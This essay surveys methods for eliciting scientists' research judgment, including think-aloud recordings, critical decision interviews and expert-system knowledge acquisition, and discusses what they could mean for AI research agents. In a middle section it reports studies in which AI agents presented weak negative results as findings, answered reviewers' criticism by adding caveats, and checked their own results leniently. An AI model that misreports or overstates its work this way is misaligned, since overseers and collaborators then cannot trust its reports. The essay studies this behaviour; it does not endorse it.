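# Eliciting expert research judgment for AI research agents: think-aloud recordings, decision interviews, paper critiques and project post-mortems

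## What research judgment is and why it has to be elicited

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the ability to tell which results to trust, which problems to pursue and what to try next. Senior scientists use it daily but write little of it down. This hinders their students, and it hinders people who build AI research agents even more. These agents are language models that use tools to plan, run and interpret research over many steps. Elicitation is any procedure for getting an expert's knowledge or judgment into a recorded form. A scientist can think aloud while she works, answer prepared questions about an old decision, record a critique of someone else's paper, or annotate the history of a project she finished or gave up.

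Imagine an ordinary case in which a doctoral student shows her supervisor a plot of a striking result. Her new training method beats the standard method, the baseline, by twelve points of accuracy. The supervisor looks for a few seconds and says, "Check the baseline first."

He noticed that the baseline levels off at 61% and remembered other groups getting about 70% from the same model on the same data. He inferred that the student had probably tuned her own method and left the baseline on its default settings, in which case about nine points of her twelve-point gain came from the extra tuning. He then decided that she should spend an afternoon retuning the baseline before starting the three weeks of follow-up experiments she had come to discuss. That decision rests on weighing the afternoon against the three weeks she might waste, a comparison he did not mention and may not have made consciously.

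If the gain survives, the paper will include a sentence stating that both methods had the same tuning budget. If the gain disappears, there will probably be no paper. Either way, readers will learn nothing about the remembered 70%, the suspicion, or how the supervisor weighed an afternoon against three weeks. A person or model that learned research only from papers would see many well-tuned baselines but almost never see a researcher doubting one.

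### Why papers leave it out

Part of the reason is convention. In his Nobel lecture, *The Development of the Space-Time View of Quantum Electrodynamics*, Feynman (1965) said that scientists write their articles to "cover all the tracks". They leave out the blind alleys and the wrong first idea, and no journal offers a dignified place to publish what they actually did. A recent commentary, *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, takes up Feynman's complaint and recommends that researchers keep a running record of consequential choices, rejected alternatives and the points where a human overruled the AI. Where convention is the only obstacle, the remedy is easy, since the supervisor could have written down the 70% if anyone had asked him to.

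The other part is harder because it is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face, for example, without being able to list the features they go by. The supervisor may have used some tacit knowledge in those few seconds. Perhaps the plot looked wrong to him before he remembered any number, and he found the number afterwards as a reason. If the student asks him to explain, he will cite the 70% either way, so she cannot tell whether it led to his judgment or came to him afterwards.

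It is an open question how much of research judgment is tacit, meaning that experts cannot put it into words, and how much they could explain but have not written down. Asking scientists for their reasons should recover most of it if most of it is merely unwritten, but if most of it is tacit, a record of what experts chose will be more useful than a record of why they say they chose it. Some definitions imply that it is tacit. *Research Taste*, a short reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, calls it the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Others define it by the choices themselves. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) defines it as the judgment of which experiments are worth running before anyone knows their outcomes, and *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the judgment of what to read, which problems to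 pursue and which methods to try. Definitions of this second sort seem preferable here because they leave open how much a good chooser can explain.

### The first attempt to put experts into machines

Engineers ran into Polanyi's problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, use the term for programs that solve problems by applying substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise. In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford began one of the earliest such projects, DENDRAL, a program for working out chemical structures from mass spectra. They did so partly to study how scientists get from evidence to hypotheses. The experience convinced them that such a program's power comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from the generality of its reasoning method, which meant that someone had to collect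 that knowledge.

Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how engineers elicited an expert's knowledge for PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital. They sat with one expert physiologist and worked through 100 cases picked to span the range of diseases. From these they drew 55 rules of the form "if these measurements exceed these values, then conclude emphysema, with this much confidence". No medical textbook of the time contained the rules. The engineers put each batch into the program, ran more cases and showed the expert the results. Wrong diagnoses that followed logically from his own rules sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated him. Each round exposed gaps to fill. On 150 new cases, the program's diagnoses agreed with the expert's roughly 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how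 strictly one counted a match. The work took less than 50 hours of the expert's time.

That result is encouraging, but it comes from medical diagnosis, not research. PUFF received the same measurements for every patient and chose among a few diseases and grades of severity. A scientist deciding what to work on next year has no fixed set of measurements or list of possible answers.

Feigenbaum wrote that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", which is close to Polanyi's view, but he added that a patient second party can uncover this private knowledge by working with the expert on many highly specific problems. The PUFF engineers got their rules from cases, and the expert discovered what he had left out by watching the program fail.

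The method was slow and, unlike programming, did not get faster with practice. Engineers had to repeat it for every new field, and experts who describe their own procedures in interviews leave steps out. Builders called this stage the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. In 1986, organisers planned a workshop on the subject for about 40 specialists and received about 120 papers. That same year, Bobrow and colleagues warned of unrealistic expectations about expert systems. Machine learning later avoided the bottleneck by learning from examples instead of stated rules. That works where examples exist, but for research judgment they mostly do not, because published papers report results and leave out most of the decisions behind them.

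### Three kinds of judgment and how soon reality answers

The word "judgment" covers decisions that differ a good deal in how quickly a researcher finds out whether she was right.

Judgments about results are the quickest to check. The student retunes her baseline and knows by evening whether her supervisor's suspicion was right. Over a career, a scientist makes thousands of these judgments and learns whether many of them were right, so there is good reason to think experience improves this skill.

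Finding out whether an experiment was the right choice takes longer, usually days or weeks, and the answer is incomplete because a researcher who runs experiment A never learns what B would have shown. In Kanke's study, six frontier models each read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments per paper and ranked them, once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. A separate agent then attempted all 415 proposals, so even the lowest-ranked ones were tried. Few human laboratories have the resources to do this with their own ideas.

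It may take years to learn whether a scientist chose the right project. By then the outcome also reflects luck, funding and the quality of the work, and the projects the scientist turned down have no outcome at all. Experts have therefore had the least feedback on project choice, and their opinions about it should be trusted least without further evidence. But project choice is also where expert opinion is most needed, because nothing else is available in time.

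### What a recording could be used for

If someone had recorded the supervisor's remark together with his reasons, a developer of AI research agents might use the record in three ways.

The developer could use it for evaluation by showing an agent the plot and the student's plan, asking what to do next, and comparing the answer with the supervisor's. A few dozen such cases may be enough to learn something, but each needs a trustworthy label. The supervisor might have been wrong about the baseline, and even the outcome of an experiment can mislead. In one group of Kanke's experiments, four agents tested the same idea about how a model's errors affect its output, and all three AI reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three agents had said in advance that a difference of 5 percentage points would count as success, and they succeeded, while the fourth had said 8 points and failed.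 Using success or failure as the label would have marked equally good ideas differently.

A second possibility is to add the remark as a rule in the agent's prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts work: "before building on a large gain, check the baseline". This is worth trying even for one rule, and it takes almost no effort. But the rule has to work in other cases too. The supervisor said to check this baseline because 61% looked low to him, and an agent that applies the rule without that condition will waste time checking sound baselines. The condition is the valuable part of the rule, and also the part an expert is most likely to leave unsaid.

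The last option is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. The model is trained on situations paired with expert choices, so nobody has to state a rule, and in principle it could pick up judgment that the experts themselves cannot explain. But fine-tuning needs many examples. With only a few, the model can just as easily learn an incidental feature of the cases, such as one supervisor's dislike of a particular dataset. Senior scientists have little time to supply examples, and PUFF needed 100 cases for a much narrower skill.

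A recording can be good for one of these purposes and useless for another. A verdict on a paper, given without reasons, can serve as a test item if other experts agree with it, but it contains no rule to put in a prompt. An hour-long account of a single decision might yield an excellent rule but would still be only one training example.

### Why the question has come back

For decades this was a problem for psychologists and for managers worried about retiring staff, but it has become pressing for AI because agents now do so much of the rest of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a standard test in which a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster, and by April 2026 the company's best model was making it about 52 times faster. On the open problem of whether a weak model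 can supervise a stronger one, two human researchers closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week, while a group of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, report comparable success on ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, all of which public benchmarks could already measure.

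Agents do worse without a fixed score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, then asked the papers' own authors to review the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small, hand-made or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults along the way, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both authors rejected the agents' papers. The study covered only two papers, the human reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and stronger models have appeared since. But *Into the Unknown* (October 2026) reported a similar result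 for follow-up work to 15 papers from US national laboratories. The original scientists supplied the ideas, and the agents still failed to carry them out properly. The reasons it gives include lenient checking of results and reluctance to abandon a failing approach. These look more like failures of judgment than of technical skill, and they suggest that agents execute research well mainly when someone else has specified the experiment and the measure of success.

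The evidence on how well agents choose what to do is thinner and less favorable. Kanke found that an agent's top-ranked experiment matched the one AI auditors valued most more often than a random pick would, but could not show that the ranking beat taking the first experiment the agent had written. Zhong and colleagues had agents write more than 90,000 proposals from literature that stopped at the end of 2025, then compared them with what human researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers at only 18% of the rate at which the papers matched each other. That figure partly measures conformity, and the human authors had the advantage of knowing what happened in 2026. Still, in blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that resembled no human paper, so these were apparently not good ideas that people had overlooked.

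AI companies still appear to leave research judgment to people. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use agents internally, and according to Kanke, it found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

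Anthropic suggests that research taste may be one more thing that models are bad at for a while and then learn. Its evidence comes from 129 moments at which a researcher working with an AI agent took a wrong turn. Given only the work up to that point, Anthropic's best model of November 2025 proposed a better next step than the human's in 51% of cases, and its best model of April 2026 did so in 64%. The improvement over those five months is probably real, but the results don't show that models have overtaken researchers, because Anthropic picked moments where the human had gone wrong.

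However, the test depended on a second model that did the scoring and had access to how each session eventually turned out. Research proposals don't yet have outcomes to check against, and even experienced people often disagree about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) estimates that human researchers match its expert labels on 77% of selected pairs of safety proposals, compared with 60% for the best model tested. If models do acquire good taste in projects, whether from expert examples or from getting more capable, developers who don't want to wait years for the outcomes will need a record of good human judgment to compare them with.

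## Thinking aloud while doing research

In concurrent think-aloud, a person says her thoughts while she works. If the supervisor who said "Check the baseline first" had done this while he looked at the student's plot, a recording would show whether he mentioned the 70% before his verdict or only afterwards. In retrospective think-aloud, the person watches a recording of her work and says what she was thinking at the time. Psychologists were already using think-aloud in the 1930s and 1940s to study creative reasoning and chess, but most current advice on using it is based on a theory by K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon.

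### What people can and cannot report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that a person can reliably report little more than what she is paying attention to. Her short-term memory holds only a few items at once, perhaps four, and she can put these into words directly. She has to retrieve anything older from long-term memory, which keeps only part of it. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head can report intermediate steps such as "carry the three" and "three hundred fifteen". If she adds 3 and 4, she can report only "seven", because she remembers the answer without going through any steps.

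The theory distinguishes three levels of verbalisation by how much work comes between the thought and the words. At Level 1 the thought is already in words or numbers, and the person just says it. At Level 2 it has some other form, such as the shape of a curve, and she has to find words for it. This may slow her down, and she may leave some thoughts unspoken when she is busy, but she still thinks about the same things in the same order. At Level 3 the request gives her extra work. She may have to pick out thoughts of one kind, as drivers did when experimenters asked them to report every traffic hazard they saw, or give a reason for what she did.

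For anyone recording scientists, the important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A researcher who mutters "that's odd, it dips" is reporting a thought. If someone then asks her why the dip is odd, she has to relate it to things she may not have considered, and answering can change what she does next. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, point out that the two kinds of speech sound different. People thinking aloud talk in fragments and rarely correct themselves, while people explaining their thinking check that the listener can follow and drift towards orderly methods that are easier to describe. A fluent, well-organised recording therefore suggests that the researcher was explaining rather than thinking aloud.

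The theory also predicts what will be missing from a think-aloud recording. Recognising something familiar can take as little as 50 to 100 milliseconds, and only the result reaches short-term memory. Practice has a similar effect on longer procedures. Ericsson and Simon compare a well-practised skill to a compiled computer program, which typically runs about ten times faster than an uncompiled one but no longer shows its intermediate results. The chess psychologist Adriaan de Groot noticed that grandmasters thinking aloud often didn't mention information that led them straight to a move. Similarly, the supervisor might be able to say "that's low" about a baseline of 61% without being able to say how he saw it.

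In their later article, Ericsson and Simon report that experts, despite having had the most practice, do voice planning, evaluation and reasoning about alternatives when they think aloud on representative tasks from their fields. They also report that this reasoning accounts for much of the experts' advantage. An expert may recognise a problem silently and then weigh what to do about it in a form she can report. If so, recordings of scientists should be better at showing which options a researcher considered than at showing what she noticed.

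People tend to go quiet when a task becomes very demanding, for instance when they are changing their whole view of a problem, and in research those are often the moments most worth recording. A live recording still captures more than memory does. Most stories of sudden scientific insight come from people looking back, often years later. When the psychologist Helen Durkin had people think aloud while solving block puzzles in the 1930s, some reported that ideas came to them suddenly, but her records always contained the steps that led up to those ideas.

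### How to run a session

The first decision is whom to record. Van de Wiel (2017), in *Examining expertise using interviews and verbal protocols*, notes that most professions have no objective measure of performance, so researchers identify experts by experience, job titles, prizes or colleagues' opinions. For research judgment, it is probably best to ask colleagues whom they go to for advice, since prizes also reward luck.

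The task has to be typical of the expert's work but hard enough that she cannot do it automatically. *The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994), a practical guide written partly for builders of expert systems, suggests having a second expert choose the problems and asking participants afterwards whether any seemed unusual. Tasks that already involve talking, such as lab meetings, are unsuitable. Interpreting an unfamiliar result or planning the next experiment would work well.

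The instruction should be short, for example "Please keep talking out loud while solving the problem." The guide warns against "Tell me what you think", because people hear it as a request for an opinion. The interviewer should also tell experts that speaking naturally matters more than being easy to understand, because the interviewer can clear up an unclear remark later but can't recover a thought the expert never voiced.

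The expert then warms up by thinking aloud on a practice task, such as multiplying 24 by 36 mentally. Most people get used to thinking aloud within a few minutes. If someone still finds it difficult after 15 minutes, van Someren and colleagues advise giving up on that person. The experimenter should use the warm-up to correct anyone who starts analysing her own thinking, because once the real task begins, the experimenter should interrupt only when the expert stops talking, and then say only "Keep on talking". Not interrupting is hardest for an experimenter who knows the field and can see the expert going wrong.

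For research tasks, the recording should include both the screen and the voice, because neither is enough alone. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* argues that eye movements show where someone reading in a second language looked, but that further evidence is needed to tell whether she was summarising or comparing. A screen recording has the same limitation. Typed notes are a poor substitute for speech, since one experiment on creativity found that people judged and censored their ideas more when they wrote them down. Transcribing by hand takes about ten times as long as the session. Software can now do most of the typing, but a person or program still has to interpret each remark.

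Finally, the expert watches the video, preferably the same day. The interviewer stops it where the expert went silent or abruptly changed direction and asks, "What were you thinking here?" The question should be about that moment, because the expert may answer a general question, such as "How do you read these plots?", with a theory about how they work. It also should not suggest an answer. A yes to "Were you checking for overfitting?" is weak evidence, because the expert could say yes without remembering anything.

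Van Someren and colleagues found that discussing a transcript with an expert could bring out knowledge missing from the session. But people also add, drop or alter steps when they look back, which is one reason *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations* used concurrent think-aloud to compare experts with novices. By the time of the review, a scientist may also know how her analysis turned out, which could influence what she adds. Anything she adds should be labeled to distinguish it from what she said live.

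### Does talking change the thinking?

Psychologists call it reactivity when a method of eliciting thoughts changes those thoughts. The usual test compares people who talk during a task with people who do it silently. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) summarises a meta-analysis of 94 such studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011). People who only voiced their thoughts performed about as well as people who stayed silent, while people who also had to give further information, such as explanations, performed better. This matches what Ericsson's theory predicted, though he was testing his own theory.

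Van Someren and colleagues mostly reject the argument that developers of expert systems should ask experts for explanations if explaining improves their performance. An expert who is trying to look rational tends to hide the parts of her field that she understands poorly. She may even refuse to answer a question when she has a strong feeling about the best solution but cannot justify it. A study of research judgment would then lose some of its most valuable material. A developer may still want the explanations, because a faithful account of a scientist is only a means to a good research agent. A sensible compromise is to record the work first and ask for explanations in a separate session.

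The finding that plain think-aloud is harmless has exceptions. In one experiment that Double and Birney describe, older adults gained an average of 11 IQ points on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns, when they thought aloud. Younger adults did not, and three other tasks showed no effect. The experimenters suspected that talking helped the older adults ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this. In other studies, thinking aloud has changed people's accuracy at simple addition and at choosing between two gambles. These comparisons need an agreed way to score the answers, which many research decisions lack. A scientist can probably think aloud about a plot without reading it differently, but that is an extrapolation from other tasks.

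### Do people know why they decided?

A person might report her thoughts without changing them and still be wrong about what caused her decision. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people pick a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would, and they are right when the real cause is also plausible.

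Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which people's behaviour changed without their noticing. In one by Zimbardo and colleagues, people took a series of electric shocks while doing a learning task and then agreed to do it again. Those given a weak reason for repeating it learned faster the second time and reacted less physically to the shocks, as though the shocks hurt less. But they did not report significantly less pain than people given a good reason. In another experiment, Bem and McConnell changed people's opinions by having them write essays against their own views. When asked what they had believed a week earlier, the participants gave their new opinion. A scientist who has changed her mind about a project could make the same mistake even when answering honestly.

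Ericsson and Simon reply that most of these experiments asked for things participants could never have remembered. Some experimenters told people they had taken more shocks than average and asked why. The participants had not been comparing themselves with anyone, so they had no reason to recall and had to guess. Other experiments asked people how they would have reacted under different conditions, or asked so long afterwards that the relevant thoughts had probably faded. Ericsson and Simon also re-examine a 1931 problem-solving experiment in which some people who got a hint later failed to mention it. Only those who described the solution as coming in a single step left out the hint.

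They concede that these experiments provided little data on what people were paying attention to, so part of their reply is speculation. But the two sides disagree less than it seems. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and what intermediate results they have reached, which is what think-aloud is meant to record. There is good evidence that such reports match behaviour, at least in simple tasks. In 34,408 trials of a card-sorting experiment, people put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would only 11 times.

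The objection is much more serious for rationales. A decision record lists the options and evidence a scientist considered and her reason for choosing. A live recording is good evidence of what she considered but weaker evidence of why she chose, even when she sounds certain. If the supervisor says "61, we got 70 on that" and then "check the baseline", we can reasonably believe that he had the 70% in mind. That it caused his verdict is still an inference, though a stronger one than if he had first mentioned it when the student asked.

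### What recordings of scientists have found

Most psychologists who study scientific reasoning have used undergraduates and artificial problems. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) describes two earlier exceptions. In one, from 1983, Voss and colleagues asked political scientists, chemists and undergraduates how they would raise crop production in the Soviet Union. The political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was and then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists did no better than the undergraduates. Both groups spent little time analyzing the problem and listed many concrete solutions. Only specialists on the Soviet Union backed their proposals with long chains of argument.

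The other exception is closer to research judgment. In 1993 Schraagen asked four groups to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a house brand. The groups were psychologists who studied the senses, psychologists from other fields, graduate students and undergraduates. Both groups of established psychologists worked systematically. According to the verbal records, they first made sense of the problem, then chose a general type of experiment, then filled in the details, and they ran through the study in their heads. But other specialists rated the designs by the psychologists who studied the senses much higher. The other psychologists' designs were logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons.

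That practical knowledge would be hard to get from textbooks on experimental design, and Schraagen's result suggests that it does not transfer between specialties, even within psychology. Recordings of a few excellent scientists in one area may therefore teach an agent how to approach designing an experiment, but not which designs will fail in another area.

Schunn and Anderson's own study gave participants a more typical scientific problem. The task was to find out which of two theories explains why people remember material better when repetitions are further apart. The participants were 4 psychologists who studied memory, 6 who worked in social or developmental psychology, and 30 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon. They designed experiments on a computer, which logged every keystroke and returned realistic results from a mathematical model of memory, so they could use one result to plan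 the next experiment. The two groups of psychologists shared many skills that were not specific to memory research, many of which the undergraduates lacked. According to *General and Specific Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, a conference paper on the work, some of these general skills were not unique to scientists. With only four memory specialists, the study could easily have missed differences between them and the other psychologists.

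These studies suggest that scientists have skills worth recording, but they don't show whether scientists describe those skills correctly. Feldon tested this in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (2010) by having researchers with different amounts of experience design a simulated experiment and analyse the data. Their explanations of how they were solving the problem were "largely inaccurate" when compared with what they did. Inaccurate statements were more common when the researchers were thinking more abstractly, such as when building a mental model or assessing a situation.

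This result is the most worrying one for eliciting research judgment, because sizing up a situation is a large part of that judgment. Ericsson and Simon could answer that explaining how one solves a problem is Level 3 verbalisation, which their theory never claimed to be accurate. That would be a fair defence of think-aloud, but it also means that asking a senior scientist to explain her methods, which is the obvious approach and how most students learn them, may produce a description of methods she does not follow.

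### A worked example

In this invented transcript, an interviewer has asked a researcher to think aloud while she fine-tunes a model. She opens a plot of its training loss, which measures the model's errors on the examples it is learning from.

| Time | What she says or does | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| 0:03 | "Going down, going down, nice." | Shows that she looked at the training loss first |
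| 0:09 | "Huh. There's a step. Six thousand-ish." | The cue; keep it with an image of the plot |
| 0:14 | "Learning rate drop? No, it's constant on this one." | An explanation she considered, and the evidence against it |
| 0:20 | "192 thousand examples, batches of 32, so… six thousand. It's the second epoch." | An inference that anyone can check |
| 0:31 | Nine seconds of silence while she opens the validation loss | A gap to ask about during the review |
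| 0:40 | "Flat since five thousand. It's just memorising. Kill it, I'm not paying for two more epochs." | The decision, with evidence and a stated reason |
| 0:52 | "You should always look at validation first, because that tells you if it generalises." | General advice, which she did not follow herself |

An epoch is one full pass through the training examples, and validation loss measures errors on examples held back from training. When a model begins its second epoch, its training loss can drop suddenly because it has memorized examples from the first. This can look like progress even when the model is getting no better at anything new. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, can also make the loss drop, but she ruled that out.

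A developer could turn the first 20 seconds into a test by showing an agent the plot and the run's settings and asking what it would check. The recording also supplies a usable rule: if the training loss drops suddenly, the agent should check whether the drop falls at the start of an epoch, and look at the validation loss, before treating it as progress. The condition that the loss drops suddenly comes from what she did and is missing from her closing advice. That advice may well be good, and a developer could keep it as her opinion, but it misdescribes how she read this plot.

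The transcript does not show how she spotted the step among the ordinary bumps in the curve, and she probably could not explain it. It also does not show whether she was right to stop the run. To find out, someone would have to let a copy of the run finish or ask other researchers what they would have done.

### Recordings made for AI

An early forum post proposed that AI alignment researchers record their work so that future models could learn from it. The author thought models might learn more from the process of research than from finished papers, and suggested sources such as document edit histories, screen recordings, keystrokes, meetings and spoken commentary. The author knew of no one in any field who was collecting such data to train AI.

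Commentary seemed likely to require the most effort from researchers, so the post recommended that most of them do it only occasionally, if at all. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda estimated that narrating an hour of his normal work would make it take 10 to 20% longer. If his guess is about right, a scientist who narrated an hour of work every week would spend only five to ten extra hours a year. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle, because recordings can contain unpublished results and the voices of colleagues who never agreed to take part. The post suggested letting researchers store their own files and decide when to release them.

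Nanda had already published a video of himself working on a small research problem, in which he trained a toy language model without the usual information about word order to see whether it could learn the order anyway. Videos like this are easy to collect and show much that papers leave out, including what a researcher looks at and when he changes his mind. But Nanda made his to teach, and a teacher has good reason to explain himself and tidy up his reasoning. Anyone using such videos as data should separate what the researcher says about the plot in front of him from what he says for the audience.

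Le's *ScholaWrite2.0* describes a pilot that records people's own ongoing research. Three researchers with different levels of experience each recorded two sessions of one to two hours from the same project, for a total of 6 to 12 hours. Afterwards they reflected on their goals, their difficulties and their attitudes to AI tools. Le argues that AI assistants can see what a researcher is doing but not why, so the labels designed for the pilot cover the action, the strategy behind it and the goal it serves in the wider research. The plan was then to label the sessions and look for places where AI responses differ from what the researchers expected.

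In the invented transcript, the action would be opening the validation loss, the strategy would be testing whether the model is memorising, and the goal would be deciding whether the run is worth its cost. An annotator can see the action on the screen but has to guess the strategy and the goal unless the researcher names them. When the annotator guesses, the plausible but wrong reasons that Nisbett and Wilson worried about come from the annotator instead of the researcher. Six sessions are far too few to train a model on, but they are enough to test whether two annotators choose the same labels.

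Recording two sessions from one project also helps show how an earlier result affects a later choice. Slower decisions are much harder to record. A scientist may take three months to give up on a project, and some of the thinking will happen while she is driving or making dinner. Ericsson and Simon note that people have trouble recalling such stray thoughts unless asked soon afterwards. A recorder on her desk might capture her stopping a bad run, but it would probably miss most of what led her to drop the project.

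## Interviewing scientists about decisions they have made

Think-aloud recordings miss most slow decisions, such as giving up on a project, but a scientist can describe these afterwards if asked the right questions. Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of interview and observation methods for describing the decisions, cues and knowledge behind skilled work. Some of these methods start while people are working. For *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*, Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues (2015) had 20 doctors think aloud during colonoscopies, then went through the video with nine of them. Others rely entirely on memory. A report by Naturalistic Decision Making (2023), a group for people who study decisions in real working conditions, lists uses ranging from crime scene examination to child welfare.

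The critical decision method (CDM) is probably the most suitable interview method for studying past research decisions. The interviewer takes the scientist through one real, difficult case several times, using fixed questions. Gary Klein and two colleagues published the method in 1989, building on a technique from the 1950s in which interviewers collected accounts of specific events instead of general opinions.

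### Going through one case several times

The interviewer and the scientist first choose a case to discuss. "Tell me about a project you dropped when a colleague would have carried on" is a good request because it elicits an event in which the scientist's own judgment made a difference. The scientist then tells the story once, with few interruptions.

On the second pass, the interviewer and the scientist build a timeline. Months of research are harder to remember in order than an hour-long emergency, so it helps to have dated emails, lab notes or code changes available. The interviewer reads the sequence back and the scientist corrects it.

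Next they look for decision points, the moments when her view of the situation changed or she could reasonably have done something else. Carrying on counts as a decision if a sensible colleague might have stopped. Scientists rarely mention these points unless asked, because nothing visible happened at the time.

In the third pass, which is the longest, the interviewer asks prepared questions, called probes, at each decision point to draw out a cue, option, goal or reason. In the last pass, the interviewer changes one fact at a time and asks whether the decision would have changed. The table below lists probes reworded for research decisions.

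| What the probe is for | Question | Follow-up to a vague answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | "What did you see that week that bothered you?" | "Which plot? What would it have looked like if all was well?" |
| Goals | "What did you want from the project at that point?" | "Would a clear negative result have been enough?" |
| Options rejected | "What else could you have done next?" | "How close did you come to doing it?" |
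| Analogues | "Did it remind you of an earlier project?" | "What was different this time?" |
| What a novice would miss | "What would a new student have made of these results?" | "What would the student have done the next day?" |
| Knowledge at the time | "What do you know now that you didn't know then?" | "When did you find out?" |
| What if | "If the second dataset had worked, would you have gone on?" | "How well would it have had to work?" |

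Most of these questions ask for explanations. Ericsson and Simon warned that asking for explanations during a task can change how a person does it. In these interviews the decision has already been made, so the questions can't change it. They can still affect the scientist's memory of it, which is a good reason to get the whole story before asking any of them.

The novice probe is especially useful with people who supervise others. In interviews for *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*, Price, Kim and colleagues (2020) learned most from faculty who worked closely with graduate students and from managers of inexperienced staff. These supervisors had watched beginners fail and knew which mistakes beginners make.

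### What neonatal nurses noticed

The best-known demonstration of CDM is a study Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published in 1993. They interviewed experienced neonatal intensive care nurses about how they recognised dangerous infections in premature babies. Of the 70 cues the nurses described, 25 were missing from the medical and nursing literature of the time.

In a follow-up study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) looked at necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40% of the babies who get it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. She interviewed 14 nurses whose managers had named them as experts in assessing patients, and five less experienced nurses. The experts averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, and the others had one to three years. Each interview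 took one and a half to two hours.

Every nurse first described a case in which she suspected the disease and was right. After the timeline and the probes, Militello asked for a case in which the nurse wrongly suspected the disease, and another in which the baby had it and she missed it. Anyone interviewing scientists should do the same, because a scientist who describes only a project she was right to drop will make her cues look more reliable than they are. She should also describe one she dropped too early and one she continued for too long.

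Militello divided the cases at each point where the nurse's assessment changed, which gave 117 segments, or about four per case. Two raters independently coded 24 of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was about 0.8 on which cues were present and how worried the nurse was, but only 0.5 on what the nurse did.

Nursing textbooks tended to list the signs of the disease without separating early ones from late ones, whereas the nurses linked them to different responses. One or two early digestive signs, such as a growing girth, made them suspicious enough to look for more. Two or more of these together with signs of infection, such as a change in the baby's colour or activity, usually led them to call a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, meant calling the doctor at once. They also considered each sign in the context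 of the particular baby, and searched the chart for a harmless explanation before worrying. This is much closer to a usable set of rules than the textbook lists because it includes the conditions for each response.

Surprisingly, Militello found few differences between the experts and the newer nurses. She suggests that two years may be long enough to learn these strategies, though with only five newer nurses she could have missed real differences. So the interviews recovered knowledge missing from books, but not necessarily knowledge that only experts had. If the same is true of research, an interviewer could get much of what papers leave out from postdocs, who have more time than senior scientists. Militello did not test whether nurses who learned the rules caught the disease earlier.

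### Twenty-nine decisions that scientists make

Price and colleagues applied a shortened version of the method to science because they wanted to list decisions that students could practise. They interviewed 52 experts from ten fields of science, engineering and medicine, most of them university faculty and the rest mainly from industry. They recruited all of the experts as volunteers through their own networks.

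The researchers began with 22 informal interviews. After the first seven, they drafted a list of decisions and asked the other 15 people what to add or remove. They then held 31 structured interviews of about an hour each, in which experts described step by step how they had solved a problem of their choice from their work, usually a research project, a design or a diagnosis. Among other things, the interviewers asked the experts how they chose which way to go first, what other solutions they considered, how they knew the work was done, and how a student would have approached the problem.

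The coders looked for choices between alternatives. Sometimes the expert stated one outright, as when a molecular biologist listed the questions she faced: which cell to use, which gene to edit, and how to tell whether the edit had worked. Often the coders inferred a choice from an action. When an ecologist said she had analysed her bird data separately because the animal groups seemed too different to lump together, the coders recorded a decision to split the problem into parts. Merging overlapping items reduced the list from 42 decisions to 29. As a check, two coders worked separately on two of the interviews, and in each they disagreed about only one of the 29. Much of this coding required people who knew the field well enough to recognise implied choices, so it would be expensive to repeat on a large scale.

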